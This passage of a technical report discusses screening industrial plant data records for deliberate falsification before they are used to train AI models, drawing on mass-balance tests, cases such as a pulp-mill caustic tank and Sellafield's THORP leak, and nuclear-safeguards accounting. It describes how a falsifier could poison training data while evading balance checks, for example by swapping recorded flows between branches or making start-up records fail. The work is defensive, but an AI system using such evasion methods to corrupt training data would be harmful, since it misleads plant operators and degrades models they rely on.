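| Meter bias or leak of 0.5 t/h | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary noise (standard deviation) | 1.7 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

A late clock or a filling vessel accounts for a fixed number of tonnes of discrepancy, which matters less over a longer period, whereas the discrepancy from a bias or a leak grows every hour. But a constant falsification looks like a bias, and a falsification that someone later reverses looks like stored material. The way a discrepancy changes over time therefore narrows down the innocent explanations without ruling out tampering.

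### A caustic tank at a pulp mill

Han, Shah and colleagues, in *Detection and Diagnosis of Data Reconciliation Problems*, quote an industrial engineer who called reconciling chemical tank inventories "a struggle even at the best of times". They studied the tank that supplies caustic soda solution to a pulp mill in Whitecourt, Canada. The tank is 6.8 m across and 6 m high and feeds six pipes, each with a flow meter and a valve whose position the mill records. Trucks refill it at intervals, and no meter measures the deliveries.

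The mass balance is therefore useless during a delivery. Between deliveries the inflow is zero, and the fall in the tank's contents should equal the total outflow. A balance over a single minute is still of little use, because one millimetre of level is about 36 litres. A pipe carrying 15 litres a minute would take more than two minutes to lower the level that far.

Han and colleagues examined 40,000 one-minute readings, covering about 28 days. The imbalance did not average zero, and the process engineer confirmed that the tank was not leaking. Assuming that the level sensor was accurate, they estimated each flow meter's scale factor, the ratio of recorded to true flow. Five factors lay between 1.01 and 1.05, all with confidence limits that included 1. The sixth was 1.735, with limits of 1.42 and 2.06.

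The mill then found the cause. Someone had recalibrated that meter to a range of 0 to 15 litres a minute, but the control system still converted its signal as if the range were 0 to 25. The ratio of the two ranges is 1.67, close to the estimate. After the correction, the imbalance averaged roughly zero.

A person who multiplied the stored flow by 1.67 would have produced the same estimate. The balance only led the engineers to look for a mismatch between the two range settings, and finding that mismatch established an innocent cause.

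The confidence limits for the five sound meters extend at least 0.17 either side of the estimate, so a 10% change to any one of those records would probably not have stood out in a month of data. The fit also combines the constant offsets of all six meters into one number, so it cannot reveal a fixed amount moved from one outflow record to another.

For continuous monitoring, Han and colleagues added six relations that link each valve's position to its flow. These relations also work during deliveries, but the mill has to estimate their coefficients from past records, and the coefficients change with wear. A faulty flow meter violates both the mass balance and its own valve relation, while a faulty valve-position sensor violates only the valve relation. On 29 May 2003 the system raised an alarm because the mass balance and the fifth valve relation had failed together. The process control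 engineer confirmed a problem with the fifth flow meter.

A faulty level sensor and a leak both violate only the mass balance, so the system cannot tell them apart. To falsify one outflow and still satisfy every relation, a person would also have to change the recorded valve position and tank level. The unmetered deliveries would make this easier, because the recorded level could return to its true value during a delivery without violating any balance. Delivery weights from the supplier would reveal that change if the mill stored them separately.

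### Well flows in a Norwegian oil field

The later system that Sjulstad and colleagues describe compares three estimates of each oil well's flow and calculates a balance for each 24-hour period. Unusual operation can look like a fault in its results. In November 2022 it sometimes flagged all three estimates for one well at once. On 13 November the test statistics were 8.7 for the virtual meter based on a physical model, 5.1 for the one trained on data and 4.1 for the physical meter.

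The wrong estimate did have the highest score. The well had moved outside the conditions the physical model covered, and engineers had adjusted the model to compensate. But they knew this only in hindsight, and the system's automatic rules could not identify the wrong estimate.

In January 2023 another well entered conditions that were rare in the trained meter's data, and the meter's estimates became inaccurate. The system flagged the error on 3 January but missed it on the days before and after. Sjulstad and colleagues attribute the missed days to their strict significance levels, which ranged from 0.01 down to 0.0001 depending on the type of measurement. These levels correspond to limits of about 2.6 to 3.9 on the test statistic.

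They agreed with the field's production engineers to be cautious about removing flagged measurements automatically. They give examples instead of measured detection and false-alarm rates, and say that nobody has yet shown statistically that the detections improve the reconciled flows overall. The deployment shows that such tests can run on a working oil field, but not how often they would reject honest segments.

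### A procedure for screening segments

These cases and the earlier results suggest the following steps.

1. Obtain the raw records. Export the readings from before any reconciliation or manual correction, together with the compression settings, units, meter ranges and edit log. Keep the export where the historian's users cannot change it.
2. Align the times. Find each clock's offset from events that several meters register, such as a pump starting, and apply one fixed offset per clock. Choosing whatever shift makes each segment balance best could hide records that someone has moved in time.
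3. Select steady periods or add accumulation terms. Accumulation terms are better wherever the plant records tank levels, because they keep start-ups in the data. To identify equipment that is out of service, Stanley counts how many key variables lie outside their normal ranges and lets the majority decide. A screen should use this result to explain a stray flow reading, and leave the reading itself unchanged.
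4. Estimate the noise, its correlation over time and the usual imbalances on a clean baseline. Decide how large a persistent bias to tolerate.
5. Test the balances at several window lengths, with limits that allow for the number of tests.
6. Check the range, rate of change and scatter of each raw signal. Greg Stanley and Associates point out that a stuck meter has a standard deviation near zero and that calibration work can cause sudden jumps. Averages hide both.
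7. Locate the suspect meters, using the measurement test and any extra relations such as valve positions.
8. Accept, quarantine or investigate. Accept a segment that passes, or one with a documented fault that engineers can correct. At the pulp mill, multiplying the recorded flow by 15/25 would have been enough. Quarantine a segment with a likely but unconfirmed fault, which means keeping it but not training on it. Investigate when no innocent cause fits or the edit log shows unexplained changes.

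The window lengths in step 5 determine which errors the screen can find. Suppose a segment lasts one week and the plant tests the four-stream network on every hour, every day and the week as a whole. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 1%, the plant can allot a third of that 1% to each window length.

| Window | Number of tests | Limit for the global statistic | Constant error on F1 that reaches the limit |
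|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 168 | 21.7 | 6.0 t/h |
| 1 day | 7 | 15.3 | 1.0 t/h |
| 1 week | 1 | 11.4 | 0.34 t/h |

An error of the size shown in the last column has roughly an even chance of being detected. The figures assume independent hourly readings and no tolerance for bias, so detection would be worse in a real plant.

Krishnan-Dumitrescu and colleagues recommend the calendar day for plant accounting. Shorter periods can be unrepresentative, and longer ones obscure the product movements and deliveries that explain an imbalance. In screening, daily balances likewise help trace the cause of an imbalance, but used alone they would usually miss a steady error of 0.34 t/h.

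### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose a plant divides its history into 10,000 segments and someone has falsified 10 of them. The screen has a false-alarm rate of 1% and detects 80% of falsified segments.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Falsified | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Only 8 of the 108 alarms, about 7%, come from falsified segments, so an engineer who treated every alarm as proof of tampering would usually be wrong. The screen is still useful because it reduces the share of falsified segments in the accepted data from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000.

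Raising the alarm limit makes each alarm more credible, but the test then misses more falsifications. If the test statistic is normally distributed and falsification only shifts its mean, raising the limit enough to reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lower the detection rate from 80% to about 53%. The plant would then have about 10 false alarms and 5 true ones, and would train on the other 5 falsified segments.

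A follow-up check that uses different evidence is often better. Suppose engineers compare the 108 flagged segments with delivery notes and maintenance records, and the comparison clears 95% of the honest segments but also 10% of the falsified ones. About 5 honest and 7 falsified segments remain flagged.

The overall false-alarm rate depends on the number of tests as well as the limit for each one. Twenty independent tests per segment, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag 18% of genuine segments, or about 1,800. Keeping the overall rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.05% per test.

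Real alarms also tend to cluster. A wrong range setting like the one at the pulp mill would affect every segment until someone corrected it, so 100 alarms might have only a few causes. Grouping alarms by meter and date would reduce the number of investigations. The plant's actual false-alarm rate would also be much less predictable than the 1% figure suggests.

The 80% detection rate applies only to falsifications that violate the balances. If 5 of the 10 falsified segments satisfied every balance, the screen would find about 4 of the 10.

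### What the model loses

False alarms are not spread evenly across a plant's operation. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 segments are start-ups, and the screen rejects half of these but only 0.5% of the rest. It rejects about 50 start-ups and 50 other segments, so its overall false-alarm rate is about 1%. A model trained on the accepted data would be missing half of the start-ups, and an engineer could not tell this from the overall rate.

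At the Norwegian field, the trained virtual meter failed because the well had entered conditions that were rare in its training data. Retraining it requires measurements from those days. If a plant discarded every flagged day, those conditions would stay rare in the training data, and the next model would fail under the same conditions. Chan and colleagues tested a learned controller that avoids actions poorly supported by its data. If start-ups were missing from that data, such a controller could also treat sound actions as risky.

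Someone could exploit this without getting any false values past the screen, by making start-up records fail their balances so that the plant discards them. A plant should therefore track the rejection rate separately for start-ups, shutdowns, upsets and normal running. It can also use independently checked examples to set separate limits for each, and try to recover a rejected start-up record from another copy before discarding it.

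Training on reconciled values would avoid these losses, but reconciled balances always close, which hides the evidence of tampering. In the software that Krishnan-Dumitrescu and colleagues describe, a user can also change the input values, their standard deviations and the list of flows, and rerun the reconciliation until the balance looks satisfactory. The user then approves it, and the software sends the results to the plant's main database. This is normal accounting practice, but someone could use the same steps to hide a falsification. A training set should therefore keep the raw readings and the original imbalances alongside any reconciled values, with a record of every manual change.

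### The clean baseline

Every threshold in the procedure depends on a period of records that the plant assumes to be genuine. If someone has already falsified those records, the screen can flag genuine data as well as miss the falsification.

Suppose someone has added 5 t/h to the record of F1 throughout the baseline. The engineer finds a usual imbalance of 5 t/h at the splitter, attributes it to meter bias and subtracts it from later readings. Records with the same falsification now appear to balance. An unfalsified record of 100, 60, 40 and 100 t/h appears to be 5 t/h short and gives a global statistic of 15, so the screen rejects it.

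Fitted relations have the same weakness. The scale factors at the pulp mill depend on the accuracy of the level sensor. If someone had made every recorded fall in level 10% too large, all six flow meters would have appeared to read about 9% low. Rounding also affects the factors. The tank's dimensions give a measurable volume of about 201.6 m³, but Han and colleagues used 200 m³, which makes every flow meter appear to read 0.8% high.

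Assuming that past records are clean also conflicts with current security advice. According to CSO Online's *Dismantle implicit trust in OT networks, CISA tells critical infrastructure operators* (2026), the American cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies told operators to design their controls as if adversaries were already inside the network. A plant that follows this advice needs a baseline from outside the historian, and it has three main options for getting one.

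| Baseline | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design data | Tank dimensions, balance coefficients, reaction proportions, stated meter tolerances | The plant may differ from its drawings, and a stated tolerance is not the actual noise |
| Calibration records | Each meter's bias and range on a known date | Meters can drift between calibrations, and the same intruder may be able to edit the records |
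| Independently stored measurements | Noise and usual imbalances in real operation | They often cover few meters or short periods, and they preserve any error already present when the meter sent its reading |

None of these sources is enough alone, but they complement each other. Design data are best for the coefficients of the balances, because editing a database doesn't change a tank's diameter. Calibration records are best for bias. Estimates of the actual noise have to come from measurements, preferably from a period that a separate system recorded directly from the meters.

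The plant can then compare each meter's standard deviation in the historian's past data with that in the separate recording. A standard deviation estimated from 100 independent readings is usually within about 7% of the true value. If a meter's standard deviation is estimated at 2 t/h from the historian and 1 t/h from the separate recording, chance does not explain the difference. The meter may have changed, or someone may have added scatter to the baseline to widen the alarm limits.

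Few plants seem to have estimated their measurement noise carefully. When Bagajewicz reviewed the field in 2003, only a handful of researchers had worked on estimating measurement variances, and he knew of no significant use of their methods in practice. A plant that sets these variances by judgement should at least store them, along with the thresholds, where people with access to the historian cannot edit them.

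A plant with no independent measurements from the years being screened can compare several candidate baselines from different years. Disagreement between them would show that something had changed, but not which period's records were genuine. The baselines could also agree because the falsification ran through all of them.

### What official guidance asks for

The guidance on AI in operational technology (the systems that monitor and control physical equipment) includes recommendations that plants protect and check their training data, but none that they use mass or energy balances.

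The more detailed advice on checking data comes from NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the American security agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers AI systems in general, with operators of critical infrastructure among its intended readers. NSA and its partners ask organisations to:

- verify, as far as possible, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and sign it digitally at that point;
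- use cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal any later change, and a signed log of changes that nobody can rewrite;
- run anomaly detection before training to remove suspicious data points, and filter the data again before every training run;
- stop training and audit the database if it fails its certificate check.

A balance check could form part of the verification or the anomaly detection, and the recommendation to cross-verify data is close to recommending one. Signatures help less with old records, because if a plant signs ten years of historian data today, the signature will preserve any falsification already in the data.

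NSA and its partners also advise that slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be poisoning, but this is a poor rule for process data. Kravchik and colleagues' attacker poisoned a detector through gradual changes, while the wrong range setting at the pulp mill was an innocent change that would have taken effect at once. The partners' own document lists a switch from miles to kilometres, which would also be abrupt, as a possible cause of drift.

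The December 2025 guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC deals specifically with operational technology. It recommends that operators control who can modify data, guard against poisoning, and work with model developers so that a data integrity programme covers their AI systems. Operators should also maintain a "known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that they know when to repair a system or restore it from a backup. Where data must pass to business networks, the guidance recommends one-way transfer and audited staging areas. The staging areas would also be a sensible place to keep an independent copy.

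Two other recommendations resemble the checks described here but apply to a model's output. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to validate AI output against alternative sensors. They also tell operators to understand how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives, the same comparison that gave 100 false alarms and 8 true ones. Both recommendations could naturally be extended to training data. The guidance specifies no statistical test, window length or acceptable false-alarm rate for screening such data, and it does not discuss what a model loses when a plant discards the records that fail the screen.

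All of its recommendations are voluntary. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that an industry coalition asked CISA in October 2026 for binding baseline rules, after cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. The proposed rules would cover only equipment that federal agencies own, so they would not apply to most refineries, chemical works and municipal water plants.

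## Nuclear material accounting and deliberate falsification

Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for screening records that their keeper may have falsified. Unlike a refinery, which can choose whether to check its balances, a nuclear fuel plant under international safeguards must account for the plutonium and uranium it handles. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the accounts on the assumption that the operator may be cheating. The agency's safeguards glossary lists ways to hide a theft in the books, such as overstating shipments or understating receipts. Avenhaus and Canty (2009), in *Material Accountancy*, describe nuclear safeguards as the verification regime with the most accumulated experience.

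### Material unaccounted for

The basic quantity is material unaccounted for, or MUF. For one area of a plant over one period,

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

This is the earlier tank balance, with the sign chosen so that missing material gives a positive MUF. MUF should be zero for items that staff can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies, but it rarely is for powders and solutions because every term in the balance carries measurement error. Combining those errors gives the standard deviation of MUF, σMUF, and a MUF above a chosen multiple of σMUF triggers an alarm. A limit of 1.645σMUF gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

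The IAEA expects σMUF to be about 1% of the material at a plant that reprocesses spent fuel for its plutonium, based on operating experience in the 1970s. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough to make a bomb.

At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement uncertainty makes σMUF 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity of 8 kg, and the alarm limit is 132 kg. A loss of 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to only 6%. The loss would have to be about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities, for a 90% chance of an alarm. With the same 1% uncertainty, an annual balance can detect an 8 kg loss with 90% probability only if the plant handles less than about 270 kg a year.

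Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, concluded that inspectors still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *NPPP Urges Hague Summit to Halt Spread of Uranium Enrichment, Plutonium Reprocessing* (2014) used the study to argue against building more such plants. The arithmetic above supports the conclusion about detection for annual balances, independently of the policy argument.

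### Hiding a loss in the balance or in the books

A smaller plant might start a period with 100 kg of plutonium, receive 300 kg and ship 280 kg, which should leave 120 kg. If someone removes 12 kg, the store actually holds 108 kg, and that person can choose what to record.

| Recorded closing inventory | MUF | Overstatement of the store |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 108 kg | 12 kg | 0 kg |
| 117 kg | 3 kg | 9 kg |
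| 120 kg | 0 kg | 12 kg |

In the first row, the books are accurate, and the thief hopes that the missing 12 kg will pass as measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. The last row shows a balance-consistent falsification, in which the books are false but balance perfectly, so no test of MUF can detect it.

Operators can also adjust the balance more subtly with what the IAEA calls "MUF tuners". These are entries such as discards, transfers to waste and losses by radioactive decay, which an operator can use to bring MUF to any desired value if nobody verifies them.

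Inspectors therefore make their own measurements. Avenhaus (1981), in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*, describes the usual procedure. The operator supplies all the data, and the inspector verifies them with independent measurements. If the two sets do not differ significantly, the inspector uses the operator's data to calculate the balance. The procedure includes two significance tests, one on the differences and one on MUF.

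### The operator-inspector difference

Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they take a random sample. For a group of N similar containers of which they measure n, they scale the differences they observe up to the whole group:

D = (N/n) × the sum of (operator's value − inspector's value)

They then combine the groups, giving each its sign from the MUF equation. Closing inventory has a minus sign, so overstating it by 12 kg makes D about −12 kg.

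The sample size depends on how someone has spread the falsification. The IAEA's basic formula is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

where d is the number of falsified containers and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. Suppose the store's recorded 120 kg sits in 60 containers of 2 kg each. If the thief emptied six of them, inspectors need to check 20 for a 90% chance of picking at least one. If the thief took 1 kg from each of 12 containers, 11 checks are enough. If 0.2 kg is missing from every container, any one of them will do, but the inspector's instrument must now reliably detect a 10% shortage. Concentrated falsification calls for many checks, and diluted falsification calls for accurate ones. The IAEA accordingly divides its sample among methods that detect gross, partial and slight defects.

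Small samples also make D vary widely when data are falsified. If inspectors check only five of the 60 containers, they miss all six empty ones about 58% of the time, and D stays near zero. Each empty container they find lowers D by 24 kg, so D averages −12 kg but is never close to that value. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* explains that falsification inflates the standard deviation of D through this sampling effect. A detection rate calculated from ordinary measurement noise can therefore be quite wrong.

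### The game between falsifier and inspector

The thief can benefit from dividing the 12 kg between the two hiding places. Suppose σMUF is 3 kg and the inspectors remeasure everything, so that their own balance has a standard deviation of 4 kg. The standard deviation of D is then 5 kg. If each of the two tests has a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the overall rate is 5%.

The alternative is a single test on MUF − D. The operator's figures cancel, leaving the balance the inspectors would have calculated from their own measurements alone. This balance averages 12 kg however the thief divides the loss.

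| Hidden in MUF | Hidden in false records | Chance that either separate test detects it | Chance that the MUF − D test detects it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 kg | 0 kg | 98% | 91% |
| 6 kg | 6 kg | 70% | 91% |
| 3 kg | 9 kg | 59% | 91% |
| 0 kg | 12 kg | 69% | 91% |

A thief who knows the two tests will choose a strategy close to the third row. Against MUF − D, the choice of strategy makes no difference. The combined test is slightly worse at detecting a thief who keeps accurate records, but much better at detecting one who also falsifies them.

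The two separate tests are not independent, because both use the operator's figures. Treating them as independent in the third row would give 53% instead of 59%. In *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic derived exact formulas for this dependence and found that ignoring it was a good approximation in the realistic case they examined.

*Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data* cites earlier proofs that, under suitable assumptions, MUF − D is the optimal basis for a test over a single period, and shows that this does not hold over a sequence of periods. A falsifier who overstates one closing inventory also overstates the next opening inventory, and must then keep falsifying the records or let the shortage appear in a later balance. This need for consistency gives inspectors extra evidence, and the best statistic becomes a combination of MUF and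 D weighted by their variances. *Use of (D, MUF) and maximum-likelihood methods for detecting falsification and diversion* likewise finds that a likelihood-ratio test outperforms separate tests of D and MUF when theft and falsification occur together.

All of these methods need independent measurements. If the inspectors measured nothing, D would be unknown and the thief would hide the whole 12 kg by falsifying the books.

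### Frequent balances

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which they take many small amounts over a balance period. Frequent balances help much more in detecting abrupt diversion.

Suppose the plant that processes 8,000 kg a year closes its balance every month, after about 667 kg has passed through. If the 1% uncertainty comes from a calibration error that lasts all year, it contributes 6.7 kg to each monthly balance. With an error of 3 kg in each inventory, the monthly standard deviation is about 7.9 kg. A sudden loss of 24 kg is three standard deviations in the month it happens, but only 0.3 in the annual balance. Monthly balancing therefore raises the chance of detecting the loss from 9% to about 66%, even after the plant raises the monthly alarm limit to keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for the year.

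If the same 24 kg disappears at 2 kg a month, each month's shortage looks like a calibration error of 0.3%. Adding up the monthly balances only gives the annual balance, because each closing inventory cancels the next opening one, so the loss is still 0.3 standard deviations.

A sequential test, which updates a running score after each balance like the cumulative tests described earlier, can still detect a gradual loss sooner if the loss is large. A loss of 20 kg a month has almost an even chance of setting off the monthly alarm in the first month, while an annual balance would not show it until the end of the year. Early detection matters because the IAEA estimates that pure plutonium compounds can be turned into weapon components in one to three weeks. Falsified training data, similarly, has to be detected before the model is next retrained.

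### The Tokai shortfalls

In January 2003, government scientists said that Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, which began operating in 1977, should have extracted 206 kg more plutonium than it had, about 3% of the 6.9 tonnes it had produced. Three months later, the science ministry revised the unexplained amount down to 59 kg (The Japan Times, *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, 2003).

| Explanation | Plutonium |
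|---|---:|
| Mixed with high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Lost through radioactive decay | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unaccounted for | 59 kg |

The last figure is more than seven significant quantities, but it is also less than 1% of the plant's output and so about the size of the accepted measurement uncertainty. The balance cannot show which comparison matters more. The ministry blamed a computational error and the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium forms in a reactor, and it ruled out theft.

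Independent sampling had already exposed part of the problem. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that inspectors agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the liquid waste at random. In 1998, 21 years after inspections began, they told the Japanese authorities that their results differed from the operator's declarations. The plant then improved its sampling and analysis, and the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted material. The discrepancy was in a waste stream, which can serve as a MUF tuner when nobody checks it.

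A separate case at a Tokai fuel plant became public in 1994. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) reported 70 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, enough for nine bombs. Officials said it had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes on the production line, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). In process-plant terms, this was an unmeasured accumulation.

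### The THORP leak

THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid and weighed the solution in large suspended tanks. A pipe feeding one of these tanks cracked, perhaps as early as July 2004, and later broke completely. By the time anyone looked, 83 cubic metres of solution had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, it contained about 160 kg of plutonium, which is 20 significant quantities.

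The plant compared the amount of material measured in the tanks with the amount calculated from reactor records, and normally expected the two to agree within 0.45%. The dates below come from Nuclear Engineering International's account of the company's inquiry.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Difference of 0.59% for the first batch of fuel | Staff did not consider it significant |
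| 28 August 2004 | 50 g/l of uranium in a sample from the cell's sump | The result did not reach decision-makers |
| November 2004, February 2005 | 9 and 61 g/l in samples from a second sump | No sign that anyone acted |
| 17 March 2005 | Difference of 3% for the second batch | Staff suspected a calculation error |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final differences of 3.9% and 9% for the first and third batches | Staff asked for a camera inspection |
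| 20 April 2005 | Camera inspection finds the liquid | The plant had shut down the day before |

The balance revealed the loss, but the leak was discovered only 34 days after the first clear discrepancy, and the plant kept running for most of that time. An independent check had confirmed the 3% figure, but early results for the third batch looked normal, and everyone the inquiry interviewed had believed that a loss this large must be a paperwork error. The sump's level gauge did not help; it had produced more than 100 spurious alarms in nine months, and operators investigated two of them, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005).

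The control system's stored records contained the data for a finer balance. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, say that these records showed a growing gap between the volume one tank sent and the volume the next received. Operators did not routinely look at them. Burrows and colleagues, who worked for the operating group, add that the gap would have been noticeable only after the leak became large, around the time the accountancy measurements revealed it.

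The Tokai shortfalls came from measurement and estimation problems and from material left in equipment and waste, while the THORP discrepancy came from a leak. Neither is a proven case of falsification. They show how long a real discrepancy can go unexplained when the bookkeepers are apparently honest, but not how often the tests would detect deliberate falsification.

### Random measurements for a historian

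The most useful idea to borrow is independent measurement at random times. Occasional readings with a portable flow meter give some protection to every hour, not just the ones they cover, if nobody who can edit the historian knows which hours were measured.

If someone falsifies 100 hours in a segment of 1,000, the IAEA's formula shows that 23 readings at random hours have a 90% chance of including at least one falsified hour. If only 10 hours are falsified, the same chance requires 206 readings, which is probably too many for staff with a portable meter.

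These readings can reveal falsification that balances miss, such as moving 10 t/h from the record of F3 to that of F2 in the four-stream network. In any falsified hour, a portable meter on F2 with a standard deviation of 1.5 t/h would differ from the record by about 5.5 times the standard deviation of the difference. If someone had moved only 1 t/h throughout the segment, about 34 comparisons would give a 90% chance of detecting it at a 5% false-alarm rate, provided that neither meter had a calibration offset of similar size.

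The IAEA has some operators send regular declarations to a secure electronic mailbox, which supports inspections at short notice. These operators must commit to their figures before they learn what the inspectors will check. A plant that keeps a protected daily copy of its historian can get the same effect by releasing each day's portable readings only after it has made that day's copy. If it released them earlier, a falsifier could restore the true values for the hours that staff had measured.

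*Principles for protecting material accounting systems from data falsification* bases its organisational criteria on separation of duties, which divides responsibility for the elements of control. In a process plant, the people who can edit the historian should likewise not choose the sampling times or hold the portable readings.

Safeguards also start with a stated goal that specifies an amount, a period and a required probability of detection. A process plant could, for example, aim for a 90% probability of detecting, before the next retraining, any change that would shift a soft sensor's estimate by 2%. Engineers could then work out how many meters and readings they need, or find that the goal is unachievable. Few process plants would have anyone outside the company to check this reasoning, as regulators do at nuclear sites. ONR's *Springfields Works inspection ID 54195* (2026), from Britain's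 nuclear regulator, describes how inspectors checked whether a fuel plant's alarm levels were statistically defensible and whether its results could be traced to source data.

### Where the comparison breaks down

IAEA inspectors have the legal right to examine records, take their own measurements, check instrument calibration and install surveillance. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. A data scientist who receives a historian export has none of these powers unless the plant's managers grant them. Digital signatures are the closest equivalent to seals for database entries.

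Inspectors can also reweigh a stored container of plutonium months later if the first result looks odd, but a plant cannot remeasure flow that has already passed through a pipe. Random readings therefore have to begin before the period that the plant wants to protect, and they cannot verify older records. Inspectors deal with relatively few batches and containers, while a plant's data historian may record readings from thousands of instruments every minute. A plant would have to limit its sampling to the few streams where trusted meters are most useful.

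A thief has to remove material, so something is always missing from the true inventory, but someone poisoning a model can swap recorded flow between two branches without changing the total. A test designed to find missing material, even MUF − D around the whole plant, would not detect the swap, so the comparison has to be made stream by stream.

Screening for falsified data is in one respect easier in a process plant than in nuclear safeguards. Safeguards inspectors must allow for an operator who controls the building, staff and instruments as well as the accounting records. When a refinery screens its own data historian, its managers usually support the screening and can send someone to read a meter that the falsifier cannot reach.
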